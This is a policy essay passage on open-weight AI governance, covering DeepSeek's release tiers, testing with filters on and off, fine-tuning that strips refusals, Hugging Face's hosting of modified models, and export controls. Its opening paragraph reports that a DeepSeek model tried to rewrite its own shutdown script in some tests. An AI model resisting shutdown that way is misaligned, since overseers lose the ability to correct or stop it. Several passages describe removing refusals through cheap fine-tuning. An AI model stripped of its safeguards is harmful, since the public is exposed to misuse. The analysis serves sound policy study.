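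Filters can greatly change the result of an evaluation. DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI to evaluate one of its models, and Concordia published its findings in late November. ChinaTechNews reports that the model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of tests with the provider's filters on and 40% with them off. Anyone using the 12% figure to decide whether to publish the weights would have underestimated the problem by a factor of more than three.

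But a test without filters still examines the model that DeepSeek trained, with its refusals in place. Zhao Pengchao (赵鹏超, 2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, describes it as a second round of testing with the service's protections switched off, meant to resemble the model as outsiders receive it. Neither Zhao nor Cheng mentions testing a version fine-tuned to stop refusing. In Dombrowski and colleagues' experiments, most of the Llama 3 models refused nearly all the dangerous biology questions without outside filters, until fine-tuning removed their refusals.

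DeepSeek could still take retraining into account in the red-line analysis, which considers where people will run a model, who might misuse it and what it would enable them to do. But DeepSeek would then be estimating the effect of retraining instead of measuring it, and measuring it costs little compared with building the model.

Comparing models with one another also gives the tiers a weakness. A model counts as L1 in an area if it is weaker there than the best open-weight model of the day, however dangerous that best model is. If a rival released a dangerous open-weight model, every slightly weaker model would fall into this lowest tier. This makes some sense, since an attacker would download the stronger model. Over several years, though, the comparison could let models across the field become more dangerous through a series of small steps, a problem Wallace and colleagues raised. According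 to Cheng, DeepSeek records both the marginal and the cumulative contribution of each release to a risk, which could catch this increase if the company gives the cumulative figure any weight.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it does. DeepSeek keeps the safety margin for L3 models in an internal record, and the ethics committee that approves releases consists of at least seven people from the company's management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Outside experts can take part when the committee thinks it necessary. DeepSeek promises to publish a model card with every release, including a summary of the test results and its reasons for releasing the model, which would give critics some information to assess.

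The policy may no longer be in force. The news site Guancha (观察者网) reported in *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) that the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December. The article gives no reason for the removal and relies on copies that readers had saved.

If a modified DeepSeek model causes harm, the company's licence is unlikely to make anyone answer for it. DeepSeek publishes its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which allows anyone to change and redistribute the files and disclaims the author's liability. Cheng reports that the company's licence and acceptable-use terms also cover the harms listed in the policy. The MIT licence does not restrict use, so any restriction has to come from the other terms, which help only against a modifier whom DeepSeek can identify and sue.

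### Sites that host modified models

People who remove a model's refusals often share the result on the same sites that host the original. Chris Stokel-Walker reported in Transformer in November 2026 that Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags showing that their makers had removed the safeguards. He was mainly concerned about their use in cyberattacks.

A hosting site doesn't need to find the person who modified a model to take it down or to ask people to identify themselves before downloading it. Neither step affects the copies people already have, and anyone with the original weights can make another for a few dollars. Removal would mostly affect people who want a model without refusals but lack the skill or patience to make one. That group may include many of the people who are careless or merely curious, and some criminals.

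Tags are a poor basis for choosing which models to remove. Uploaders write them, so banning certain tags would mainly lead uploaders to leave them out. A tag also shows what the maker intended rather than how dangerous the model is, and the two did not match in Han and Takahashi's sample. A large model that keeps half of its refusals could be much more useful to an attacker than a tiny one that answers everything but may know too little to help.

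Testing the models would be better, and affordable. A 330-request test of a model with 8 billion weights costs less than four dollars, even on the slow secure hardware that Schnabl and colleagues used. At that price, 6,500 tests would cost at most 26,000 dollars plus scoring, although larger models would cost more to run. The money would be better spent on popular models without tags, because the makers of the tagged ones have already announced that the refusals are gone. A site would also need to test for dangerous knowledge and decide what to do with a model that fails both tests. Researchers have good reasons to want some of these models, for example to test defences against them.

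### The dispute over open weights

The case for limiting open weights starts from the fact that publication cannot be reversed. Webster (2026) writes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that once a model's weights are out, anyone with enough computing power can use it for cyberattacks or other harmful purposes. CFG adds that even well-meant openness can undermine safety when nobody can monitor and respond to misuse. The experiments on fine-tuning strengthen this case. A developer cannot rebut it by citing refusal training, because that training protects the public only from people who do not modify the model.

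DeepSeek's policy summary contains much of the opposing case. The company argues that open weights speed up research, let outsiders check how a model behaves, and let people keep their data on their own machines by running the model there. It also argues that customisable defences built on open models make society less dependent on a single provider.

The strongest argument for open weights, at least on this subject, is that they help research. Qi and colleagues could follow Llama 2's probabilities from one gradient step to the next because they had the weights, and the work on refusal directions and sparse safety regions needed them too. Experiments on OpenAI's fine-tuning service showed that its models lost their refusals but revealed little about how. But most of this research used models much less capable than the best available at the time, so it does not show that researchers need the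 most capable models to be open.

The economic argument is partly about price. Webster notes that the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic now compete with cheaper ones that customers can run themselves. Meinhardt and Nong (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, expect the spread of Chinese open-weight models to change which countries have access to the technology and whom they rely on for it. They see this as a reason to study how people use the models before making policy. A government that restricted its own developers would leave the market to developers elsewhere, and anyone who wanted an open-weight model would download a foreign one.

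The defensive argument is harder to assess. A hospital or a small software company could use an open-weight model to look for flaws in its own systems without sending its code to anyone. Attackers could use the same model, and they need to find only one flaw that the defenders have missed or not yet fixed. Which side gains more probably depends on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws they find, and the fine-tuning experiments don't settle that.

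Few of the participants want to publish everything or nothing. CFG proposes tiers of openness based on a risk assessment, and presents them as a way to protect openness. The Chinese government is also moving towards tiers, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Developers would release models with basic capabilities freely, frontier models would go through a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay inside the country. In practice, this must mean not publishing the weights of the most sensitive models, since people abroad could download them. Cheung and Wang explain that Beijing would not want to restrict releases much further because China has less computing power than the United States, and open weights help make up for it.

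An export control can lead a company to switch off a hosted model for everyone, but no order could do that to a published model that thousands of people have already downloaded. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The models came back on 1 July.

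Khawam nevertheless thinks that export controls can reduce the risks of open-weight models if governments apply them at the right points. The clearest point is before publication, when the developer has the only copies and a government can require a review. A review requirement would reach only developers under that government's jurisdiction, so a US rule would not cover models released by DeepSeek or Moonshot. Controls on advanced chips could limit who trains the largest models and who can run them for many users at once, but they would not prevent the removal of refusals, which takes almost no computing.
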